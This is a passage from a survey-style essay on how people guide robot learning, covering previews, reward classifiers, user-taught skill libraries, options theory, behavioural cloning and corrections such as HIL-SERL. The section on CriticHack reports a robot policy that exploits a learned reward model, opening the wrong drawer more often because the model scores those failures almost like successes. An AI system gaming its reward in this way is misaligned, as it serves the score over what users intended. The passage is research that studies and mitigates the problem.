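Previews require a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state. To show four futures, the system has to save the current state, run one primitive, restore the state and run the next. This is possible in a game, but a kitchen robot that knocks over a glass during a preview can't restore the earlier state. Christiano and colleagues don't need to restore states, because their clips can start from different ones.

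The primitives' fixed length is also a drawback. With long rollouts, the person has to pick less often during the descent, but the control is too coarse near the ground, where the craft has to stop in the right place. Rahtz and colleagues suggest fixing this with options, which have flexible stopping conditions.

The researchers were surprised that training a policy on behavioural cloning and preferences together worked worse than training on preferences alone, even though the combination uses more of the information in each demonstration. They do not explain why. Perhaps cloning taught the policy to reproduce the erratic movements of the primitives, while the learned reward favoured smoother ones. They tested only a combined loss, and suggested that later work try cloning as a first stage of training.

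### Goal classifiers become general reward models

Labelling 400 examples for each of four states means about 1,600 labels for one small game. Later work tries to avoid this labelling by using a single large model that takes a robot's camera footage and instruction as input and outputs a score. *RoboReward* (2026) tested such vision-language models on a wide range of real-robot tasks and found that none did well on all of them. Its own model, trained to give rewards, improved a real robot's learning more than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but rewards given by people still worked better.

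A policy trained on a classifier's output learns to reach the states the classifier scores highest, whether or not they are the ones the user meant. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used scores from a reward model named Robometer to train a robot arm's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the share of runs in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. With the simulator's own measure of completion in place of Robometer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

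A routine test of the reward model would not have caught the problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most failures were of other kinds and easy to spot, so they kept the average high.

Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving far from the initial policy. In theory, the best policy then multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, the arm might start with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures. If successes and wrong drawers both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and β is 0.4, the shares after training are about 30, 25 and 45 per cent.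 Wrong drawers become more common along with successes, even though the reward model never scored them higher than successes.

The problem also occurred on a physical robot, where the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials and the policies trained on Robometer did so in 24.2 per cent. Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by scoring each run on re-rendered images that showed every object not named in the instruction in its original place. The upper drawer then looks as it did at the start, so opening it further earns no extra score.

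Rahtz and colleagues' classifiers could fail in the same way if the user's negative examples included only aimless behaviour. The user could notice the problem because the interface shows her what each primitive does before she uses it, and she could then label the mistakes as negatives and retrain. A team that trains thousands of runs on a general reward model may never look at the individual drawers.

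### Previews without a resettable simulator

A robot can also show a person its planned action without simulating the result. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023), the robot proposes a primitive, such as picking something up, along with the position and angle of its gripper. The interface draws the proposal on the camera image, and a person marks it as good or bad. If the robot is supposed to pick up a broom and the proposed position is far from the handle, she rejects the proposal before the arm moves. The robot starts executing its choices only once she is confident in them. Because she doesn't see the consequences of a proposal when she judges it, the method depends on primitives whose effects people can imagine.

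World models come closer to the original previews. These are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras would show after a given sequence of actions, so they can generate several futures from one real situation. *DreamDojo* (2026) used one to predict the outcomes of several action proposals from a robot's policy. A separate value model, rather than a person, chose among the predicted videos, and the robot succeeded nearly twice as often as when it took one of the proposals at random. The surveys *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) and *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describe many systems that compare predicted outcomes before acting, and in most of them a program does the comparing. A program can compare outcomes at every step, which would exhaust a human user, but it needs a score for them, and that brings back the problem of the wrong drawer.

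Imagined futures can also be physically impossible. *RENEW* (2026) describes an agent whose world model lets it pass through the walls of a maze. A person who compares imagined runs by how well they reach the exit may well prefer one that goes through a wall, and the learned reward then reinforces the error. In *RENEW*, people instead choose the more plausible of two imagined clips. The system uses these choices to correct the world model with the same preference formula, but replaces the summed reward with the model's log-likelihood for each clip. A simulator as exact as Lunar Lander's doesn't need this correction.

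### Users who define their own vocabulary

In Rahtz and colleagues' approach, the user starts from behaviours and builds up her own vocabulary. They contrasted this with systems that start from existing words and try to connect them to a robot's behaviour. Robotics researchers have since taken the idea of a user-built vocabulary furthest, mostly with language models and often without reinforcement learning.

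The closest descendant is *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), in which a person speaks to a robot arm and a language model turns her words into a short program made of known skills. If she asks it to "pack" the candy and no such skill exists, the robot asks her to teach it. She tells it to pick up the candy, go above the bag and let go. The language model stores this as a new function that she can use at once with any object. When the robot can't find an object, she clicks on it in the camera image. She can also teach a new movement by guiding the arm through it once. A screen shows her the robot's planned path before she confirms it.

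In a study using 23 hours of robot time, eight non-experts assembled gift bags with this system and with two versions that lacked some or all of the teaching. They taught the robot 17 new high-level behaviours. With the full system, they spent 22.1 per cent less time supervising the robot, and its skills failed 67.1 per cent less often. They did not rate the full system significantly higher for predictability or trust than the version without any teaching. The authors also report that the approach works poorly for delicate tasks such as helping someone bathe, where a single example cannot capture what matters.

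Packing by this method uses no reward, learned or written. The new function can be used immediately, while the Lunar Lander policy needed 90 minutes of training. However, the function works only as well as the skills it calls. It also repeats the same steps until someone changes it, whereas the Lunar Lander policy could improve on its demonstrations through practice.

Because teaching during a task interrupts it, *ProVox* (2025), a successor from the same group, has each user set her goals and define her behaviours before the robot moves. In one of its examples, a parent who doesn't quite trust the robot splits "pack" into reaching for an object and putting it in the lunch bag, so that he can check the grasp between the two steps. The robot also suggests next steps. Users packed lunch bags 38.7 per cent faster than with a system that waited for instructions and treated everyone alike. Since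 *ProVox* both suggests steps and adapts to each user, that figure does not measure the benefit of a personal vocabulary alone.

Other systems differ mainly in how they add new skills to the library. In *Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue* (2024), people making a sandwich with a robot used remote control to teach it to pour pepper or spread butter. *MOMO* (2026) has factory workers arrange ready-made skills such as "pick" and "insert" into programs, with a 3D model of the workcell on the screen.

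*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) builds new skills without asking the user to define them. A language model turns the user's requests into programs for a simulated robot, starting with five primitives such as "grasp object". An algorithm then searches the accepted programs for recurring sequences and turns them into new functions, such as "hand object to user". Twelve novices needed fewer requests with this system than with a plain language model, averaging 1.9 instead of 5.8 to rearrange objects on a table. Eleven preferred it, although their questionnaire ratings of the two systems did not differ significantly.

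The new functions were probably not the main reason. *SkillComposer* also uses a second language model to check each program before it runs, which the plain version lacked too. In separate tests without participants, this checker accounted for most of the gain in success. The learned functions made programs shorter, but on tasks that required spatial reasoning, success fell from 76 to 40 per cent when they were added to the checker. Results varied widely between runs, so the fall may be noise, but it does not support the idea that a larger vocabulary is always better.

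Less work within reinforcement learning addresses this question directly. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), the agent invents its own skills, with one reward for making them diverse and another, learned from human preferences, for making them acceptable. Giving the preference reward more weight generally makes the skills better aligned but less varied. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) builds the reward, rather than the behaviour, out of simple parts. Users teach individual features by dragging a simulated arm, and the system can later combine those features into a reward.

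The word "skill" is now also common in work on language-model agents that use a computer, where it usually means a package of written instructions for a type of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. However, *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents often failed to load curated skills, and that irrelevant skills in the same collection made this worse.

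By October 2026, human-written skills no longer had the highest pass rate on this benchmark. *Skill∞* (2026) improved skills automatically over repeated attempts and reached a pass rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent for human-curated skills and 45.5 per cent for no skills. But measuring a pass rate requires a test for success, which the person who labelled frames of a gently drifting spacecraft didn't have until she made one.

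## When do primitives help an agent learn, and when do they hurt?

A primitive such as "stabilise descent" in Lunar Lander helps a reinforcement learning agent by replacing many small decisions with one, but each added primitive also gives the agent another option to try in every state, including the many where it is useless.

### Choices that last several steps

The standard formal treatment is that of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

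- I is the set of states where the option may start.
- π is its internal policy, which picks the individual actions while the option runs.
- β(s) is the probability that the option stops when it reaches state s.

An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. The agent follows the option's policy to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A basic action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can use the same learning algorithm to choose among basic actions and longer options.

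The algorithm needs only one change. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent takes one step and then moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If an option o runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the target for Q(s, o) becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)

The first terms are the rewards collected along the way. The last term is the value of the best choice in s′, discounted by k steps instead of one.

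Suppose the robot that shelves cups has an option "fetch and shelve", which takes two steps and earns 0 and then 1. With γ at 0.9, having one cup left to shelve is worth 0.9. The target for the first use of the option is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 1.629, which equals the value of shelving both cups with basic actions. If the agent discounted the value of s′ only once, the target would be 1.71, and the agent would overrate long options.

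Options can speed up learning because each update carries value back over the k steps an option lasts. Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each option led from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. Their planning algorithm had a model of every action's effects. When the goal was in a hallway, accurate values spread outwards from it by one cell per pass with basic actions, but with options they covered the rooms next to the goal on the first pass and the whole grid on the second.

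### Shorter solutions but more choices

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) worked out when this advantage outweighs the disadvantage of a larger action set. Their theory covers environments without randomness, where the agent has a finite number of actions and earns a reward only at the goal. It distinguishes two kinds of difficulty.

The first is learning from experience the agent already has. Each pass through that experience moves the goal's value back by one choice, so a state d choices from the goal needs about d passes. Each pass must cover every action in every state, so the computation per pass grows with the number of actions, |A|. Li and colleagues therefore define the learning difficulty as |A|·E[d], where E[d] is the length of the shortest solution, averaged over starting states.

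Before that, the agent has to find the goal. If q is the probability that random choices solve the task from a given state, the exploration difficulty is E[−log q], again averaged over starting states. The logarithm gives a few very hard states less weight, which fitted the experiments better, probably because an agent that has solved the easy states has already learned part of the solution to the hard ones.

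For example, a task might have four actions, one starting state and only one solution, twelve steps long. A person adds three primitives, each four steps long, to the four actions. If the primitives are useful, the agent can solve the task by calling them in the right order, but if they are useless, calling any of them makes the attempt fail.

| Available choices | Choices needed | One random success in | −ln q | Learning difficulty |
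|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions | 12 | 4¹² ≈ 16.8 million tries | 16.6 | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| 4 actions, 3 useful primitives | 3 | 7³ = 343 tries | 5.8 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| 4 actions, 3 useless primitives | 12 | 7¹² ≈ 13.8 billion tries | 23.4 | 7 × 12 = 84 |

Useful primitives make a random success almost 50,000 times as likely, but they only about halve the learning difficulty. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, skills help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience. They prove that in some environments a set of skills can make exploration easier but learning harder. Useless primitives make both exploration and learning harder, and a random success becomes about 825 times rarer.

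A task with a single solution is an ideal case for primitives. Most agents have to reach the goal from many starting states, and primitives can help with all of them only if the solutions have pieces in common. Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call incompressibility. Without some correction terms, it is

H[p] / (E[d] · log |A|)

H[p] is the entropy of the starting states, the average number of bits needed to specify one. The denominator is the number of bits needed to write out a solution in basic actions. With three equally likely starting states and twelve-step solutions, the two numbers are 1.6 and 24, so the value is close to 0, and one primitive per solution would be enough. At the other extreme, each of the 16.8 million possible twelve-step sequences could be the solution from a different starting state. Both numbers are then 24, so the value is 1.

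In this second case, the solutions have no common pieces to turn into primitives. A fixed sequence of four actions occurs at a given position in only one of every 256 solutions, and it could start at any of nine positions. Each use saves three choices, so three such primitives shorten the average solution by at most 3 × 9/256 × 3 ≈ 0.3 choices. But the agent now has seven options at every step instead of four, so the learning difficulty rises from 48 to about 82.

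Li and colleagues prove that every possible set of macroactions, which are fixed sequences of actions, increases the learning difficulty if incompressibility is above a certain threshold. The proof assumes that no sequence solves the task from two different states. For an agent with four basic actions, their formula puts the threshold at about 0.94. They also construct environments where macroactions always make exploration harder. More flexible options have an advantage. For example, "walk until you reach the wall" works at any distance, whereas a macroaction would need a separate version for each distance.

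The experiments used two gridworlds, a sliding-tile puzzle and a 2 × 2 Rubik's cube, each with 32 action sets. A weighted combination of the two difficulties correlated with how long four learning algorithms took, mostly at around 0.7 or higher. The lowest correlation was 0.40, and Li and colleagues had picked the weights that gave the highest correlation. In a separate test, options discovered automatically by an existing method cut the training needed to about 0.02 per cent of the original amount in a gridworld with an incompressibility of 0.15, but only to 73 per cent for the Rubik's cube, which had an incompressibility of 0.81. This test could not detect harm, because Li and colleagues recorded the training needed as unchanged whenever the options failed to help.

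### Correct options in the wrong place

An option can do what its designer intended and still slow the agent's learning. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used the grid with four rooms and put the goal near the corner of the last room. They gave an agent four options, each of which took the best route to one of the doorways. The agent could use them everywhere from the start, alongside its four basic actions. It learned more slowly than an agent without options.

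The cause was exploration. Until the agent first finds the goal, it chooses at random, and about half of its choices are options. Each option takes it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. To reach the goal from there, the agent has to choose at least five basic actions in a row, which happens about once in 32 attempts, and those actions also have to lead in the right direction.

Delaying the options or restricting where the agent could use them fixed the problem. One agent received the options only after 20 episodes, when it had partly learned which states were valuable. Another had them from the start but could not use them in the room with the goal. Both learned faster than the agent without options. The restriction requires someone to know roughly where the goal is, and a person who supplies primitives often does.

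Jong and colleagues also tried removing basic actions. One agent could use only options in the first three rooms and only basic actions in the last. It learned very quickly because it never had to explore most of the 104 cells. They consider this a better use of options than simply adding them to the basic actions.

Recent theory develops the same idea. The field overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes how the level that chooses between options can work with a simplified model of the world, while each option uses only the details relevant to it. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how ignoring irrelevant information at both levels reduces the experience an agent needs to reach its goals.

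Jong and colleagues warn that researchers can easily credit options with gains that come from something else. Several earlier methods discovered options during training and learned the options' policies by replaying stored experience. When Jong and colleagues gave an agent without options the same amount of replay, it improved just as much. In another test, agents began with overly high estimates for every action, which made them try everything systematically. These agents learned at the same speed with and without options, even when one option led straight to the goal.

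### What people supply

People are most likely to choose good primitives in areas where they know which actions recur across tasks. Many robot tasks involve reaching, grasping and pushing, but the object is in a different place each time. A separate "grasp" for every position would make the action set enormous, so robotics researchers write one grasp primitive and let the agent choose details such as the position.

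*Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov, 2021) presents a small library of this kind, called RAPS. Its "top-grasp", for example, takes four numbers: two for the position, one for how far to move down and one for how far to close the gripper. Given a camera image, the agent's policy chooses a primitive and its numbers, and a simple control loop moves the arm. The only reward was 1 for success. On 50 simulated tasks, the agent with primitives learned to solve or make progress on 43, while an agent that controlled the arm directly did so on 21.

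The advantage of RAPS over direct control held for most tasks and learning algorithms, but not all. In a simulated kitchen, agents with direct control never opened a hinged cabinet with any of three algorithms, while agents with RAPS always did. But one of the algorithms did better with direct control at flipping a light switch, by 86 per cent to 67. Dalal and colleagues also compared RAPS with skills extracted from demonstrations. The extracted skills did as well or better on some easy tasks, but were little use for tasks missing from the demonstrations.

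*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu, 2021) presents MAPLE, a method that combines four primitives with the robot's basic movements. One network chooses the primitive and another sets its parameters. Averaged over eight simulated tasks, MAPLE succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for an agent that had only basic movements.

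The primitives explain only part of that difference. Every task had a detailed reward for progress, and agents with primitives also received an "affordance score", an extra reward for aiming a primitive at a sensible place, such as grasping near an object. When Nasiriany and colleagues removed this score on a pick-and-place task, the agent failed. So they had shaped MAPLE's reward as well as its actions. RAPS is better evidence that primitives can make up for a sparse reward.

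A person can also name the steps of a task without programming any of them. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) calls such a list a sketch. In a simple crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The agent doesn't know what the words mean, and it earns a reward only when it finishes the whole task.

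The learning algorithm gives each name its own small policy and uses that policy wherever the name appears. The policy acts until it chooses a "stop" action, and then the policy for the next name on the list takes over. Because "get wood" occurs in several tasks, getting wood is the only behaviour that helps with all of them. Training starts with the shortest sketches, since random behaviour almost never completes a list of four or five steps.

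After training, the agent with separate policies completed 89 per cent of the crafting tasks, while three other methods completed between 44 and 49 per cent. One of those methods also received the sketches, but fed them into a single large policy. Given sketches for two new tasks, the agent with separate policies completed 77 per cent without further training, and the single policy completed 1 per cent.

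The simplest kind of structure is a restricted action set. In 2019, the MineRL competition asked teams to train an agent to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Agents had to learn from at most 8 million frames, or about 110 hours of play, and teams could also use a large collection of human demonstrations. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the top nine teams restricted the actions, for example by removing those that human experts rarely used. The top four teams all used some form of hierarchy. No agent found a diamond, although the best reached the last milestone before it.

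All nine teams restricted the actions, so we can't tell from the results how much this helped. The teams that used hierarchy also differed in other ways. For example, the second-placed team learned entirely from demonstrations and scored 42.41, while the eighth used reinforcement learning without demonstrations and scored 8.25. Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, that hierarchy and action pruning seem especially useful in Minecraft, which may not matter to someone who wants to compare learning algorithms.

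The organisers wanted general methods too, so they planned to remove the actions' labels and scramble their order. Later competitions disguised both states and actions, and scores fell. Hierarchy still helped under these rules. *JueWu-MC* (2021) describes a hierarchical agent that scored 76.97, while the next best scored 22.97.

By 2026, language models were doing some of the work of combining primitives. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs to control simulated robots in seven tasks. Some programs could call high-level primitives designed by people, while others had to build the same behaviour from low-level functions, such as one that calculates joint angles. Success rose steadily as the primitives became more high-level. These models choose primitives by reasoning about the task instead of trying them at random, so the calculation with 343 tries does not apply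 to them directly. They still benefit from shorter programs, which leave fewer chances for mistakes.

Other systems learn only the primitives they lack. *InSight* (2026) builds on a vision-language-action model that can already start and stop some primitives on command. For each new task, the system identifies the missing primitives and collects training data for them, often without a human demonstration of the full task. The person no longer has to design a complete library of primitives in advance.

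### The limit on what the agent can do

An agent that can use only primitives can do no better than the best combination of them. In a grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room. The primitives, called options, led only to hallways, so a plan made of options alone could never fully solve the task. When the planner could also use basic actions, it had nearly correct values for every cell after four passes.

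MAPLE had the same limit when inserting a peg into a hole. The reaching and grasping primitives brought the peg to the hole, but no primitive could make the small movements needed to push it in. The agent used primitives for the approach and basic movements for the insertion. Without basic movements, it failed at this task, and average success over all eight tasks fell from 90 to 79 per cent.

An agent that keeps the basic actions alongside the primitives has to explore more. In the twelve-step example, an agent with only the three useful primitives would succeed once in 3³ = 27 random tries, and its learning difficulty would be 9. Adding the four basic actions raises these figures to 343 and 21. But if the primitives are useless, an agent without basic actions can never succeed. Keeping the basic actions is therefore probably worth the extra exploration for someone who isn't certain that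 the primitives cover the task.

A primitive for raw movements fills only small gaps left by the other primitives. When Nasiriany and colleagues removed the reaching or grasping primitive, MAPLE could not learn pick-and-place, even though its raw movements could in principle replace the missing primitive. RAPS also includes a primitive for raw movements, but it holds one target for a fixed number of steps, so moving smoothly in a circle would take many calls.

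A RAPS primitive runs to the end once started, so the agent can't react quickly. Sutton and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, in which the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again at each step, and switches if choosing again is worth more. They prove that this works at least as well as always finishing the option, if the values are correct.

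The length of a primitive also matters. In another grid with four rooms, *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) found that abstracting over 3 steps at a time could greatly improve an agent's performance, while abstracting over 50 could start to reduce it because the agent's model of the grid lost details needed for navigation.

Newer systems still have limits of this kind. According to Fu and colleagues, high-level primitives improve results but prevent a model from writing some useful programs, such as one that tries a second way of finding an object when the first fails. *MobiAgent* (2026) compared a learned policy with their approach on two household tasks. Both systems could drive to an object and grasp it, although the learned policy grasped more reliably. Only the learned policy could then press a button or put the object in its place,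 because the other system had no actions beyond grasping.

### Does more computation make primitives unnecessary?

A more general objection is that structure supplied by humans helps at first but later hinders learning, and that methods that learn from more data with more computation eventually outperform methods that rely on it. Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of options, is the best-known advocate of this view.

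The history of reinforcement learning gives it some support. Li and colleagues point out that skills played no part in most of the field's major successes, including better-than-human play on all the standard Atari games, the training of language models on human preferences and the discovery of faster ways to multiply matrices. The results of Fu and colleagues also support it. Models that could run their programs, read a description of what had changed and try again did better with low-level functions than they had in a single attempt with high-level ones. They could even match models that had both high-level primitives and feedback, so extra computation replaced the human design, at least on seven simulated tasks.

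Defenders of primitives reply that an agent can rely on computation alone only where trials are fast. In the twelve-step example, 16.8 million trials take about 200 million steps. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second would finish them in under six hours. A robot that takes one step per second would need more than six years, even if nobody had to reset it. With the three useful primitives, the robot would need 343 trials of at most twelve seconds each, or a little over an hour.

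Dalal (2025), who was also lead author on RAPS, argues for modularity in robotics in the thesis *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale*. Vision and language models improved by training on enormous datasets, but robot data is scarce, tasks vary widely, and mistakes on physical hardware can be dangerous. Some of the most successful robots in use are still built from separate modules.

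Better simulators and larger collections of robot data would weaken this reply, and Dalal's own solution combines modules with large-scale training. For example, classical planning algorithms solve tasks in simulation, where they have the perfect information they need, and a large policy learns from their solutions.

Hierarchy may also help general methods make use of more data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that agents learning only from a fixed dataset scaled better when their algorithms reduced the number of successive decisions or value updates between an action and its outcome. Hierarchical policies can do this. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such reductions can discard information the agent needs to identify the best policy, in which case even unlimited data of the same kind would not help.

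## What do demonstrations and corrections add?

An agent with a set of primitives still has to discover which ones to call and in what order. A demonstration shows both, along with details that few people could write into a formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which minimises

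−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

over all recorded pairs of states and actions. The sum covers only the states in the recordings, so a policy can fit them closely and still fail when it acts by itself.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a delivery robot copies a human driver and picks the wrong action in 1 per cent of the states she visited. Her recordings show only well-driven trips, so once the robot strays onto the grass, it has no example of how to get back. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too. The probability that the robot is off course at step t is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 37 wrong actions over a 100-step trip. A robot that could recover at once from every mistake would average one.

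The classic worst-case bounds show the same contrast. For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the loss from cloning can be of order εT². Here that is 0.01 × 100² = 100, as bad as being wrong at every step. If the expert instead labels the states that the robot itself reaches, the loss can fall to order εT, which is 1. DAgger, which Rahtz and colleagues used as a baseline in Lunar Lander, works this way. The robot drives, and the expert records what she would have done in each state it reaches. The algorithm adds her labels to the data, retrains the policy and sends the robot out again, so the data soon includes states on the grass.

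*Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives the better bound as uεT, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the expert's remaining cost. If the expert could steer back onto the road in one step, u is about 1. If a mistake can send the robot down a flight of stairs, u can be as large as 100, at which point the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The error rate ε is also now measured on the states the robot itself reaches, including the strange ones, where 1 per cent may be harder to achieve.

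### When copying is enough

Cloning often does much better than εT². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved this for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state and whose behaviour the policy can represent. In a simple version of the argument, there are a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that would leave the expert's path at some point in a fraction p of runs agrees with n complete demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 99 per cent sure that every candidate still in agreement leaves the path in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

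If the total reward in a run is at most R, the loss is therefore under 2 per cent of R. In general it is of order R log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidates. The older bound is stated for a given error per step, whereas this one also accounts for how small that error becomes. A candidate that erred at 1 per cent of steps would make at least one error in 63 per cent of 100-step runs, so a few demonstrations would rule it out. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this result when data is measured in whole demonstrations. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning worse. The demonstrators were trained agents, which are far more consistent than people.

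An inconsistent demonstrator changes the result. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who acts well with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise slips. To match the expert's performance without the slips, a learner that has only recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows roughly as (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. With slips at 5 per cent of steps, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and over 28,000 for 200. If the learner can query the same expert about states it reaches itself, the number grows only with T². Human operators also slip, so the result may be relevant to robots, although the experiments used arithmetic problems and language models.

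Imitation is also harder when actions are continuous, because a policy can copy "turn left" exactly but can only approximate a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.05, an error of 1 millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The proof uses demonstrations that fit two different physical systems, and any simple policy that imitates them well destabilises one of the two. Demonstrations that spread widely around the ideal path avoid the problem, provided the expert's own actions keep the system stable. More complex policies can also help, such as those that output a sequence of actions at a time (action chunking).

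Nearly all large robot policies now choose actions in chunks, several at a time. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on 90 simulated tasks, policies that chose one action at a time did as well as chunked ones if they based each action on an older camera image. This contradicts the usual explanation that chunks help because fewer decisions leave fewer chances to drift. The human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. On other tasks, this delay did not fully explain the benefit of chunks. Lazzati and colleagues found that learning to predict actions at many different delays also makes a chunked policy behave like a group of models, which is more robust than a single one.

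The case for interaction also depends on how we count the expert's data. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead of whole demonstrations. Let R be the maximum total reward in a run, μ the most reward the expert can lose from one mistake, and C the effort of giving an interactive label relative to recording one step. Interactive labelling has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. If R is 100 and μ is 2, asking the expert is worthwhile even when a label takes many times the effort of a recorded step. On several simulated control tasks, interactive labelling matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although the expert was again a trained network.

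People find DAgger's labelling awkward. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so the expert has difficulty giving good corrections. HG-DAgger, a variant, lets the expert take over when she chooses and hand back control once the system is safe again. The policy learns to copy what she did while in control.

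### Corrections inside reinforcement learning

A policy that copies corrections also copies their flaws. If the task also has a test for success, the agent can start from the corrections and then improve on them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that does this on physical robot arms using camera images.

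To create the reward, the operator first steers the arm with a hand controller and collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every other step. For tasks with grasping, the researchers also added a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless grasps. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

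Next the robot practises while she watches. If the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from, she takes over with the controller and then lets go. The system keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and corrections, and one for everything that happens during practice, including the corrections. Each training batch takes half its data from each store. Suppose the demonstrations contain 3,000 steps and the robot has practised for 30,000. A random draw from the combined data would contain only 9 per cent demonstrations, but equal draws keep the human store's share of each batch at 50 per cent however long the robot practises.

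HIL-SERL uses demonstrations and corrections to estimate action values, rather than training the policy to copy them, so a clumsy correction can help the robot succeed without becoming the way it does the task. Discounting also favours speed. HIL-SERL took an average of 4.8 seconds to insert a memory card into a computer's motherboard, while its imitation baseline took 8.3 seconds. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, success is worth 0.62 after 4.8 seconds and 0.43 after 8.3.

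Luo and colleagues tested the system on seven groups of tasks, including assembling parts of a motherboard, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, passing an object between two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. The final policies succeeded in all 100 trials of every individual task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt around its pulleys took 6. In another task, the arm used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower. Live corrections were impractical for this task, so the robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

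The imitation baseline was mostly HG-DAgger, with the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. The baseline's success rate averaged 49.7 per cent, ranging from 2 per cent on the timing belt to 95 per cent on clipping a cable into place. Its policies took 9.6 seconds per task on average, against 5.4 for HIL-SERL. The operator intervened less and less with HIL-SERL until she no longer needed to, whereas interventions did not consistently decline with HG-DAgger.

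On three tasks, the researchers also removed parts of the human input:

| Success in per cent | Memory card | Dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Imitation baseline | 29 | 41 | 46 |

These robots learned nothing from a sparse reward alone, and what else they needed depended on the task. Adding demonstrations was enough for flipping, but the dashboard policy failed every time without corrections, even with far more demonstrations than usual. No run used corrections without demonstrations, so the table doesn't show whether a patient operator could train a robot using only corrections and the reward. The 100 trials measure how reliable a finished policy is, so they don't show how often the training would work if repeated.

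### How people actually correct a robot

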